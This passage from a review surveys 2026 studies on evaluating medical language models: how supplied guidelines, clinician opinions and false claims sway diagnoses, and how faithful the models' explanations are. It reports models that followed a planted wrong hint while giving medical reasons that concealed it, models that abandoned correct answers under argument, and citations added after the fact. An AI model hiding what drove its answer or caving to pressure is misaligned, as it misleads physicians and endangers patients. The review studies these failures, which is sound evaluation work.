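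Zeng and colleagues ran all three conditions but reported results only for full-evidence answers. Their measure of improvement compares the model's wording with an unchanged copy of the old recommendation, not with what the model would have said from memory. Their results therefore don't show the size of the pull or the benefit of the new evidence over a closed book.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how much an earlier risk estimate in the prompt affects a model's new one. They had Qwen3-8B estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, and varied the earlier estimate while leaving the patient's measurements unchanged. Moving the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average.

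Some pull toward an earlier estimate is reasonable, because that estimate could reflect information the current measurements lack. There was also little reason for this model to rely on its closed-book estimates, which ranked patients only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.545, where 0.5 is guessing). But when Zeng and Zhang gave it its own previous estimate, as a system that follows a patient over time might, the error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. Harmful changes also outnumbered helpful ones in the seven other models they tested.

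### A clinician's opinion in the prompt

A physician who consults a model may tell it what they suspect. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the model's recommendations, using 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models at various reasoning settings, 21 versions in all, and ran each case 20 times per condition.

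The researchers gave each model the case alone, with expert context, or with adversarial context. The expert context was a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one, plus sensible next steps. They made the adversarial context by deleting the right diagnosis from the list and replacing the next steps with ones an inexperienced physician might suggest. In the prompt, they told the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

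| Compared with the case alone | Expert context | Adversarial context |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis anywhere in the model's list, average change | +20.4 points | −5.4 points |
| Range across the 21 versions | +9.2 to +44.2 | −29.8 to +0.2 |
| Versions with a significant change in that measure | 21 up | 14 down |
| Versions with a significant change in how often the right diagnosis came first | 21 up | 13 down |

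The gain and the loss aren't comparable. A model could achieve the whole gain by copying the expert's list, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge. The adversarial list only left out the right diagnosis, without arguing for a wrong one, and every other item on it was an alternative that experts had considered. A 5.4-point loss from an omission is therefore more worrying than it looks. The models could list at most seven diagnoses, so items taken from the clinician's list may have pushed out the right one.

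In a second experiment, a simulated clinician disagreed with the model's chosen diagnosis, arguing for the correct one if the model was wrong and a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

| Model | Changed from wrong to right (%) | Changed from right to wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 97.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5 | 74.6 | 18.9 |
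| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28 | 6–7 | about 20 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o changed their answers in response to almost any argument. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, and the difference between how often it was misled and how often it was corrected halved. This doesn't prove that reasoning made GPT-5 worse at judging arguments, because the two rates come from different cases, and the errors that remain after reasoning may be the hardest to correct.

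### Do reasons make a wrong suggestion more persuasive?

Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to the clinician's wrong diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 42.9% of cases with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as expert judgment, though their experiment can't confirm this.

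In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence was either a made-up medical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the made-up claim and 49% of the time after the assertion. Two open models were also more susceptible to the assertion.

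This result doesn't contradict the one for GPT-5. Lopez and colleagues added reasons to an assertion, whereas Linzmayer and Elhadad replaced the assertion with evidence, and the model still had to work out the answer from it. The apparent source also had a large effect. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 points more often when an assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when the same kind of assertion came from a patient.

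*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models stick to correct answers when the prompt contains false medical claims. Averaged over 11 model versions, one false claim lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Claims attributed to a guideline or other official document overturned 69.5% of correct answers, and claims attributed to patients overturned 18.5%. Warning that the added context might be false reduced the share of overturned answers by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models tested with the warning.

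These rates apply to claims written to mislead, so they don't predict how often a hospital system would fail. Some of the claims may also have made the question ambiguous. Clinicians and clinical researchers reviewed a sample of 89 items and found that the original answer clearly remained correct in 84%.

The problem in the invented table also occurred in a second test by Zhou and colleagues. The prompt contained a true claim for the right option and a false one for each of the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without the claims, but 18.7% of the answers that had been right without them became wrong. That is about 13 of every 100 questions, and nearly as many must have changed from wrong to right.

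### What should a good model do?

A model that always trusted its memory would ignore false claims in supplied text, but it also couldn't use new knowledge. Supplied text helps most where a model's training is out of date, which is also where the text will contradict what the model learned. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, found that web search improved Gemini models' adherence to recently updated guidance by 4.6 points, compared with 0.8 on a broad set of clinical scenarios.

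Trusting the supplied text completely is no better. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a nonsense word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. Nine models mostly reported the result as if the treatment were genuine. Even when a prompt encouraged scepticism, the replacements raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. The questions asked what "these studies" showed, so a literal answer was defensible, but a physician would at least point out that something was wrong with a trial of mustard gas.

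A good model would weigh the text's source and date, check the text against the patient's findings, and mention the conflict. For the invented woman with an ejection fraction of 34%, it might answer HFrEF and add that the guideline in the prompt uses a different cutoff from the one the model learned. The physician could then check which edition applies.

Accuracy alone can't measure this, so a tester needs to know for each case whether the supplied text is correct, and report at least three rates:

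- **Justified changes:** of the answers that were wrong without the text, the share that a correct text makes right.
- **Unjustified changes:** of the answers that were right without the text, the share that a wrong text makes wrong.
- **Misreadings:** of the answers that were right without the text, the share that become wrong although the text is correct.

In the invented table, these are 24/30 (80%), 11/15 (73%) and 2/50 (4%). A model that ignores every text scores 0% on the first two, and one that follows every text scores 100% on both, so the difference between the first two is a rough measure of how well the model tells good text from bad. Here the difference is only 7 points, even though accuracy rose by 11 points.

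How much each rate matters depends on how often the texts are wrong and how much harm each error does. Reporting them separately also shows whether a safeguard merely makes a model less likely to follow any supplied text, right or wrong. In the clinician study, adding a statement that the clinician was unsure of their reasoning restored most or all of the correct diagnoses lost to adversarial context in three models. It did so without reducing the benefit of expert context, so this safeguard apparently did more than make the models resist supplied text.

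Someone still has to decide which changes are justified, and an old answer key can mark a justified change as an error. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on current cancer guidelines and tested it on two parts of MedGUIDE, the benchmark built from decision trees. The model's score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer, where the guideline hadn't changed, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on lung cancer, where it had. They attribute the fall to the outdated key. That is plausible, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which are much stronger models, scored 85.1% and 82.1% against the same lung cancer key. Either those models still recommend outdated treatment, or the key isn't outdated enough to explain the fall.

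One remedy is to include the old recommendation among the answer options. The question template in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) offers the current recommendation, the previous one and two other plausible choices, so a tester can distinguish a model that is out of date from one that is wrong for another reason.

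## Does supplied knowledge improve the explanation, or only its match with the reference?

Supplied knowledge can improve an explanation's match with a physician's reference, but hardly anyone has tested whether it improves the reasoning behind the explanation. Giving GPT-4 the premises in DiReCT raised its explanation match but not its accuracy. The model may have reasoned better or merely repeated the premises. To find out which, a tester has to change the evidence and see what happens to the answer. In their review of the field, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) found one clinical study that did this, by removing evidence piece by piece, but it gave its models no extra medical knowledge.

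### Four qualities of an explanation

Researchers use words such as "faithful" and "grounded" for at least four different qualities, and supplied text can raise the score for each of them without better reasoning:

| Quality | How researchers measure it | How supplied text can raise the score by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation match | Compare the model's reasons with a physician's | The model repeats sentences on which the physician also relied |
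| Factual correctness | Check whether each statement is true | The model copies true statements, relevant or not |
| Support by the cited source | Check whether the source backs the statement | The model attaches a source to an answer it already had |
| Faithfulness | Change or remove the evidence and rerun the model | The model obeys any rule it receives, good or bad, and cites it |

The names of these measures are often misleading. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), physicians read a pool of retrieved documents and list the claims that a "faithful" response should contain. Comparing a response with that list measures explanation match, so a model that receives the same documents could score well by summarising them.

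Scoring against a single reference can also penalise a sound explanation. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, give the example of a British and a Brazilian guideline on chest pain that reach the same recommendation about a blood test by different routes. When training a model, they therefore compare its reasoning with several possible routes. But they measure similarity by counting shared words, so a model can still raise its score by copying a guideline's wording. And because DiReCT's physicians knew the diagnosis in advance, even an explanation that matches theirs perfectly matches a justification written afterwards.

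A model can easily give facts that are correct but irrelevant. If it mistakes the 71-year-old woman's heart failure for pneumonia and receives the pneumonia criteria, it can copy a dozen true statements from them into its explanation.

A citation can likewise be correct without having influenced the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the model had not relied on the document it cited. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a model may answer from memory and then add a plausible citation. Such a citation can still help a physician look up a threshold, but it does not show that the model would change its answer if the guideline changed.

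### A more accurate model can write worse explanations

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate worked solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. This is called distillation. They tested the small model on the 1,273 MedQA questions before and after the training, and used a third model, Kimi-K2.6, to check each step of its written reasoning for factual errors. Two clinical experts also checked a sample of steps without knowing which model had written them.

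| Qwen3-8B on MedQA | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one answer per question | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| Accuracy of the most frequent of 64 answers | 74.7 | 84.1 |
| Steps with an error, according to Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6 | 50.3 |
| Steps with an error, according to the first expert | 22.8 | 35.8 |
| Steps with an error, according to the second expert | 23.7 | 36.6 |

Keeping only the explanations that end in the right answer doesn't solve the problem. On the 784 questions the model got right both before and after training, the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. In one case, the trained model confused impaired ability to dilute urine with impaired ability to concentrate it, but still chose the right option.

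The exact error rates are uncertain. The experts agreed with each other on 81.6% of the steps, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.56. With other judge models, the increases were smaller, the smallest being 7.7 points.

Part of the increase apparently came from the 4.3% of worked solutions that DeepSeek wrote after seeing the correct option. It was shown the option because it couldn't otherwise produce enough correct solutions. When the researchers repeated the small model's training without these solutions, the rise in errors on a set of 500 questions shrank from 16.0 to 11.8 points.

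The training may also have made the model's answer depend more on its reasoning. Jiang, Peng and colleagues interrupted the model at successive points and asked for its choice. Before any reasoning, the original version gave its answer a probability of 0.75, and the trained version gave its answer 0.64. The trained version also settled on an answer later. So the reasoning could have become somewhat more faithful but less correct.

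This audit varied the training and supplied no medical knowledge. Adding criteria to the prompt might well reduce factual errors, since it gives the model correct statements to use. After distillation, a weaker model, Mistral-7B, rose in accuracy from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its share of faulty steps fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. But the main result is a good reason not to infer the quality of an explanation from the accuracy of the diagnosis.

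### Tests that tell use from repetition

The test with altered thresholds can also separate use from repetition, if the tester reads the explanation along with the diagnosis.

The alteration must be large enough to change a decision. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which gives guidance on planting errors in medical text, rejects changing a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85 because no clinician would treat the patient differently. It recommends altering a threshold that triggers action, such as the potassium level at which a patient needs same-day emergency assessment.

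Suppose the tester again lowers the limit for HFrEF from 40% to 30%, which moves the 71-year-old woman into the mildly reduced group, and gives this rule to a model along with the notes of 100 patients whose ejection fractions lie between 31% and 39%. The numbers of notes below are invented:

| Diagnosis | Limit in the explanation | Notes | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly reduced | 30% | 55 | The model applied the supplied rule |
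| HFrEF | 30% | 30 | The model repeated the supplied rule but didn't apply it |
| HFrEF | 40% | 10 | The model relied on memory and reported that |
| Mildly reduced | 40% | 5 | The model applied the supplied rule but gave the remembered one as its reason |

The explanation quotes the supplied limit in 85 notes, but the diagnosis agrees with that limit in only 60. A tester who looked only at the explanations would overestimate how much the model uses the criteria. If the prompt had supplied the correct criteria, the 30 explanations in the second row would have matched the physician's reference, even though the model would have answered HFrEF from memory and quoted the 40% limit from the prompt.

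Some of those 30 could be errors in comparing two numbers, so the tester should also run the correct criteria on the same notes. Patients with an ejection fraction of about 22% make a useful control, because they have HFrEF under either rule. For these patients, changing the limit should change the model's explanation but not its diagnosis. The tester should count separately any HFrEF answer that also states that 30% is not the usual limit, since the model evidently processed the rule and rejected it.

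A tester can also change the patient's details and leave the rule alone. For *MamaBench* (2026), a test on maternal and child health, experts wrote pairs of cases that differ in as few details as possible but have different correct diagnoses. A model shows "diagnostic fixation" if it gets the first case right and gives the same diagnosis for the second. In heart failure, if a model changes its answer when the note has a new ejection fraction but not when the criteria have a new limit, it uses the patient's data but takes the rule from memory.

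Another test is to delete a premise that the model cited and run the model again. If the answer changes, the premise probably mattered. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the premise, but it may also have learned it in training or had enough other evidence. The test is therefore more informative with rules the model can't have learned in training, such as a hospital's own protocol.

Measuring how strongly a model prefers a diagnosis makes a removal test more sensitive. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) reports an experiment on cases of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The researchers removed a family history that named the disease and measured the change in each model's margin, its preference for the correct diagnosis over the alternatives. The margin fell by 6.13 for BioMistral, which changed its diagnosis, and by 9.50 for a Qwen model,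 which kept its diagnosis, so checking only the final diagnoses would have missed the larger drop.

Clinicians can also judge explanations without seeing a reference, so that a model gets no credit for reproducing the reference's wording. In an audit for *MERLIN-DDx* (2026), two clinicians compared pairs of explanations that the same model had produced by two methods for 42 hospital admissions. They saw each explanation beside the patient's note, without knowing which method was used. They judged whether the note supported the stated facts and whether those facts supported the diagnosis, then chose the better explanation in each pair.

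Blinding clinicians would be harder in a comparison of closed-book and knowledge-grounded explanations, because exact guideline thresholds would often reveal which explanations were knowledge-grounded. Clinicians also can't tell from the text whether the stated reasons led to the answer, so their ratings can't replace the experiments with altered criteria.

Question format affects how well raters agree. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo recommend yes/no questions over rating scales, citing a study in which this change raised average agreement between judge models by 0.45. They also cite an audit in which raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points. Wang and colleagues reported raw agreement for DiReCT's judge, which probably makes the judge look better than it is.

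### Do the stated reasons drive the answer?

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), the clinical study that Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo found, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model answered in up to five steps and supported each step with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

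Afolabi and colleagues see this as a sign that the models often justified their answers afterwards, but it is weak evidence for that because patients usually have several findings that support the same diagnosis. If a tester removed the mention of three pillows from the invented woman's note, any competent physician would still diagnose heart failure from the blood test and the scan. The researchers acknowledge that removing one passage at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the evidence matters.

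They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. This is true of the rates but not of the number of answers. For ChatGPT, the published figures imply that removals corrected about 33% of the wrong answers and made about 5% of the right ones wrong. But ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so removals corrected about three answers and made about five wrong, and its accuracy fell by two points. For the other two models, the difference between the rates could be due to chance.

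Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a hint that named a wrong option to each question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the hint.

| With a hint to a wrong option | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

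Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points, so the hint changed many of the answers. But ChatGPT and Gemini gave medical reasons for those answers and did not mention the hint. The researchers used a program to search for mentions of the hint, and it may have missed subtle ones.

A prompt that contains criteria usually encourages the model to cite them, so the model may cite a criterion that had no effect on its answer. The number of times a model mentions its criteria is therefore a poor measure of how faithful its explanation is.

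Five physicians also rated the three models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. They flagged made-up facts in at most 0.7% of the ratings for any model. A model's answers can therefore satisfy physicians even when its answers on another test hid what influenced them.

### Requiring the model to cite a graph

*Cite What You Explore* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BAR, a system that supports its predictions with links from a medical graph. When a patient leaves hospital, BAR estimates the risk that one of eight diseases will first appear in the patient's records within 30, 90 or 365 days. This forecasting task differs from diagnosis. A language model plans a route through the graph, for example from an irregular heartbeat through a blood clot in the heart to a stroke. It then selects and checks links along the route, and the system cites up to five of them,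 each with its source.

This design makes it harder to add a citation after the prediction. The language model can affect the risk score only through the links it keeps, and the system takes its citations from those links. A cited link was therefore an input to the prediction, though perhaps a minor one, because the patient's record also contributes to the score.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each cited link was relevant to the patient's risk. They also replaced parts of the system to see how the predictions and citations changed. The table gives results for MIMIC-III, an older version of the hospital database behind DiReCT. AUPRC measures how well a system picks out the few patients who develop the disease.

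| Version of the system | AUPRC (%) | Relevant citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 19.5 | 77.1 |
| No checking of the links | 16.8 | 61.2 |
| Follows the best-documented links | 15.8 | 65.4 |
| Follows links at random | 13.9 | 59.5 |

The system produced 77.1% relevant citations with the language model's planning and 59.5% when it followed links at random. Planning therefore accounts for about 18 points. The rest comes from the prepared graph, which had already been reduced to links that connect common conditions with the disease in question, and from the system's checks on the links it found.

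Prediction and citation quality also changed separately, so a hospital that wants both has to measure each one. Following the best-documented links gave more relevant citations but worse predictions than the version without checks. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of the training that rewards valid citations, the predictions hardly changed, but the citations became much less relevant.

Chen and colleagues' relevance score doesn't measure truth, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the system's full reasoning is medically correct. For 16% to 20% of the predictions, depending on the database, the system found too little evidence, so it used the patient's record alone and cited nothing.

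### What do explanations do for doctors?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how the format of an AI explanation affects radiologists' diagnoses. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. The experiment did not vary the knowledge supplied to the model.

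| Format | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (points, 95% interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75 | 25–31 |
| Five diagnoses | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65 for the first, 80 for any of the five | 63–80 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80 | 30 |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation given with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Radiologists who saw the list were much more likely to follow GPT-4 when its first choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so physicians stop looking for other possibilities.

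Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, partly because GPT-4's advice was more often correct in that format. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. When the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. The radiologists' accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis only. This comparison leaves out the cases where the advice differed most, and a separate analysis of all cases, adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the reasoning.

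Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians recognise the model's errors. The comparison with the list fits that conclusion, but the comparison with the bare diagnosis does not, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or only the diagnosis. The difference from the list may just mean that radiologists trusted the list too much.

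Errors in GPT-4's reasoning also had little effect on whether radiologists agreed with its correct diagnoses. They agreed in 90.8% of assessments when the step-by-step reasoning was correct and in 94.0% when it wasn't. Some had probably reached the diagnosis on their own and had no reason to object. But if radiologists often overlook false statements in an explanation, they are even less likely to notice that a true and properly cited criterion played no part in the model's answer.

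## Should models be tested with the book closed or open?

A hospital that plans to supply its model with guidelines needs the open-book score, because it will use the model with those guidelines available. It also needs the closed-book score on the same cases, to find out whether the guidelines are worth supplying and how the model performs without them. Researchers who prefer different kinds of test mostly disagree about which skills a physician should have without a reference.

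### The case for an open book

Krohn-Grimberghe argues in his audit of MedCalc-Bench that a physician is incompetent if they take the wrong laboratory value from a chart, but not if they can't recall a scoring formula. He attributes about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and only 3 to 5 to finding the right values in the case, which he considers the part closest to clinical reasoning. He therefore recommends that testers supply the formula and a calculator by default and score the extracted values separately from the result.

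His estimates for arithmetic and extraction are weaker than the one for recall. The arithmetic figure is the gap between two mid-range models and a stronger one with search and tools, so it includes cases that the stronger model read better. For a mid-range model, reading the case may account for far more than 5 points.

Open-book tests are also closer to how physicians work, and they don't penalise a model for not knowing about guideline changes made after its training. *Web-Based Medical Examinations During the COVID-19 Era* recommends open-book examinations because physicians have to search medical databases in practice, but it also advises examiners to write questions that a simple keyword search can't answer. The same advice applies to tests of models, since a case written from a decision tree is easy to match to that tree.

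Reviews of student examinations don't settle which format is better. *STEM exam performance*, a meta-analysis, found that students scored an average of 5.91 marks higher with open books (95% interval 2.79 to 9.04). *Effects of Transition from Closed-Book to Open-Book Assessment on Students’ Scores* cites a review of medical education in which most of the data showed no significant difference. *High‐stakes, remote‐access, open‐book examinations* (Sam, Reid and Amin, 2020) cites a review that found too little evidence to support relying on either format alone. These results are a poor guide to how much a model might gain, because a student loses time looking things up, while a model receives the text with the question.

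### The case for a closed book

A model needs some knowledge of its own to use a reference. To search for the heart failure criteria, it must first suspect that the invented 71-year-old woman has heart failure, and if her note had no NT-proBNP value, it would have to realise that one was needed. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, retrieval worked better when the model first answered from memory and then included that answer in an improved search. But a good reference can supply some of this knowledge, as the decision trees did when they helped GPT-5-mini ask for missing findings.

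A model also needs knowledge to catch a bad source, though knowledge alone may not be enough. The models that reported trial results for mustard gas as if it were a treatment almost certainly knew that it was a poison. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, tested something similar by starting each model's answer with a tentative wrong guess and letting it continue:

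| Accuracy on 11 medical benchmarks (%) | Normal | After a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.2 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on medical explanations (MedReason) | 50.4 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 44.4 | 29.3 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B had the same normal score, but Qwen's fell twice as much when the answer contained a wrong guess. Medical training raised Llama's normal score by 6 points but made it less able to recover from the wrong guess. A closed-book score is therefore an unreliable measure of how well a model rejects errors. This evidence is indirect, because the guess was in the model's own answer rather than in a document. A more direct test would give one model false texts on topics it knows and topics it doesn't, and compare how often it rejects each kind.

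Another argument for closed books is that supplying a rule can reduce a test of diagnosis to a test of following instructions. DiReCT's prompts call the premises "golden standards", which leaves the model little reason to question them. Following instructions is not trivial, however, and models in the MedGuideX test often chose the wrong action even when given the guideline passage. A hospital would want to know about these failures, and a closed-book test wouldn't reveal them.

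### Can questions be sorted into knowledge and reasoning?

If some questions test knowledge and others test reasoning, testers could open the book only for the first kind. In May 2025, Thapa and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a small classifier on questions that experts had labelled as knowledge or reasoning, then applying it to 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks. It labelled only 32.8% as reasoning-heavy, including 8.5% of the questions in MedMCQA and 65.4% of those in MedQA. They argue that tests should put more emphasis on reasoning, because a model can look up facts but can't use a search system to weigh competing diagnoses.

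The boundary is blurred. On 100 held-out questions, the classifier agreed with the original labels 81% of the time and a medical expert 79%. A formula that used only word count reached 72%, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise long questions.

One of the study's reasoning-heavy questions describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor and is sweating and wheezing, with small pupils. The case suggests pesticide poisoning, but a reader who doesn't know that pesticides cause these signs can't work out the treatment by reasoning alone. All five general models in the study scored lower on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones (o4-mini got 68.9% right, against 77.0%), but the reasoning-heavy questions may also require more facts.

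If facts can be looked up and reasoning can't, supplied text should help more with knowledge-heavy questions than with reasoning-heavy ones. Kim and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this prediction, but those of Nourbakhsh and colleagues don't. In Thapa and colleagues' retrieval experiment, the best version scored 0.4 points higher than step-by-step prompting on knowledge-heavy questions and 2.8 points higher on reasoning-heavy ones. But it retrieved similar questions with worked solutions, so the model received examples of reasoning as well as facts.

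### Recognising a recommendation and applying it

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, made a different distinction, between knowing a guideline and applying it. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had a language model write a conversation for each in which a clinician applies it. In the detection task, the tested model reads the conversation and must identify the recommendation and name the guideline. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the tested model writes the next reply.

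| Success rate (%) | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Applied the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 |

Tan and colleagues see a large gap between knowing the guidelines and applying them. But the detection task shows the model the recommendation, so a model that reads well could identify it without already knowing it. That would explain why Llama 3 8B did as well as GPT-5 at detection but only about a third as well at adherence. The adherence task is closed-book, because the model has to recall the recommendation and see that it fits. A low score could therefore come from missing knowledge or poor application.

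Adding the recommendation to the shortened conversation would help separate these causes. If Llama then gave the right advice, it had lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it. If it still didn't, it had trouble applying the recommendation.

The scoring also affects the adherence rates. Clinicians judged that nearly all the shortened conversations were a reasonable lead-in to the recommendation, but a different reply could also be reasonable and still count as a failure. The automatic judge could also credit answers that were too vague, such as GPT-4o's mention of "immunotherapy" when the guideline recommended a specific immunotherapy drug.

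### Reading the two scores together

Reporting both scores avoids having to decide which skill matters more. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, recommend something close to this, namely separate scores for each kind of information a model receives. If the prompts match in everything except the knowledge, the closed-book score and the gain from opening the book have these likely explanations:

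| | Small gain | Large gain |
|---|---|---|
| **High closed-book score** | The model already knows the rules, has memorised the cases, or has little room to improve | The model has good general knowledge but lacks something specific, such as a new threshold or a local protocol |
| **Low closed-book score** | The model misreads the case, can't apply the rule or ignores it, or the text or answer key is faulty | The model lacked the rule, or the expected name, and can use it once supplied |

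If a model scores high with the book closed and does no better with it open, a test that alters the thresholds in the supplied text can show whether the model still uses that text. This matters to a hospital that expects its guidelines to change.

A low score with a large gain is good news about the model's ability to use a rule, but it makes the model dependent on its source. Suppose model A scores 40% closed-book and 90% with the right text, and model B scores 75% and 80%. If a search finds the right text in a share r of cases, and the model otherwise answers as well as it would from memory, the expected accuracy is

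r × open-book score + (1 − r) × closed-book score

If the search succeeds in 70% of cases (r = 70%), A scores 75% and B scores 78.5%. A is the better choice only if the search succeeds in more than about 78% of cases. A hospital that looked only at open-book scores would pick A without knowing this. A would do even worse against B if wrong passages misled it.

### When the closed-book score leaves no room

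A model that answers nearly every question correctly without reference material can't gain much from having it. Zhao and colleagues' Med Evidence Bench includes 319 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations, and ten models answered between 311 and 318 of them correctly. Reference material could raise the weakest model's score by at most 2.5 percentage points and the strongest model's by at most 0.3, so a gain near zero wouldn't show that guidelines are useless to the models.

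The same models earned only 18% to 45% of the available points for interpreting full laboratory reports, with no retrieval system for the general-purpose models. Zhao and colleagues caution that the two parts differ in format and content, so the drop doesn't measure the difficulty of applying knowledge. The report scores leave plenty of room for a gain, but a model with the guideline in its prompt could gain some points without interpreting the reports any better. Many points required the model to state the relevant rule and name a source, which it could do by citing the guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation.

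Memorised test cases also shrink the gain. Suppose a model gets 60% of unfamiliar cases right without criteria and 80% with them. If it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test and gets those right either way, its scores become 70% and 85%, and the gain falls from 20 points to 15. A better measure here is the share of closed-book errors that the criteria remove:

(open-book score − closed-book score) / (100% − closed-book score)

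This figure is 50% with or without the memorised cases, because they add no errors to either score. It becomes unreliable when few errors remain. For the model with 318 right answers out of 319, it would depend on a single question.

Thapa and colleagues found that several datasets used to train medical models contained questions from the benchmarks. The public version of one such model, MedReason-8B, scored 53.8%, while a version they retrained without the known overlaps scored 50.4%. Other differences in training may explain part of the gap. Removing known overlaps doesn't catch reworded questions, so testing on new cases is safer.

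### Comparing commercial products

Comparisons of medical products with general models usually give each system one score, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence contributed. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for physicians. For the version published in June 2026, the researchers tested newer general models and added 100 questions based on physicians' real queries, with blinded physicians grading the answers. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, they added the questions after peer reviewers objected that general models had learned the answers to the public test questions in training.

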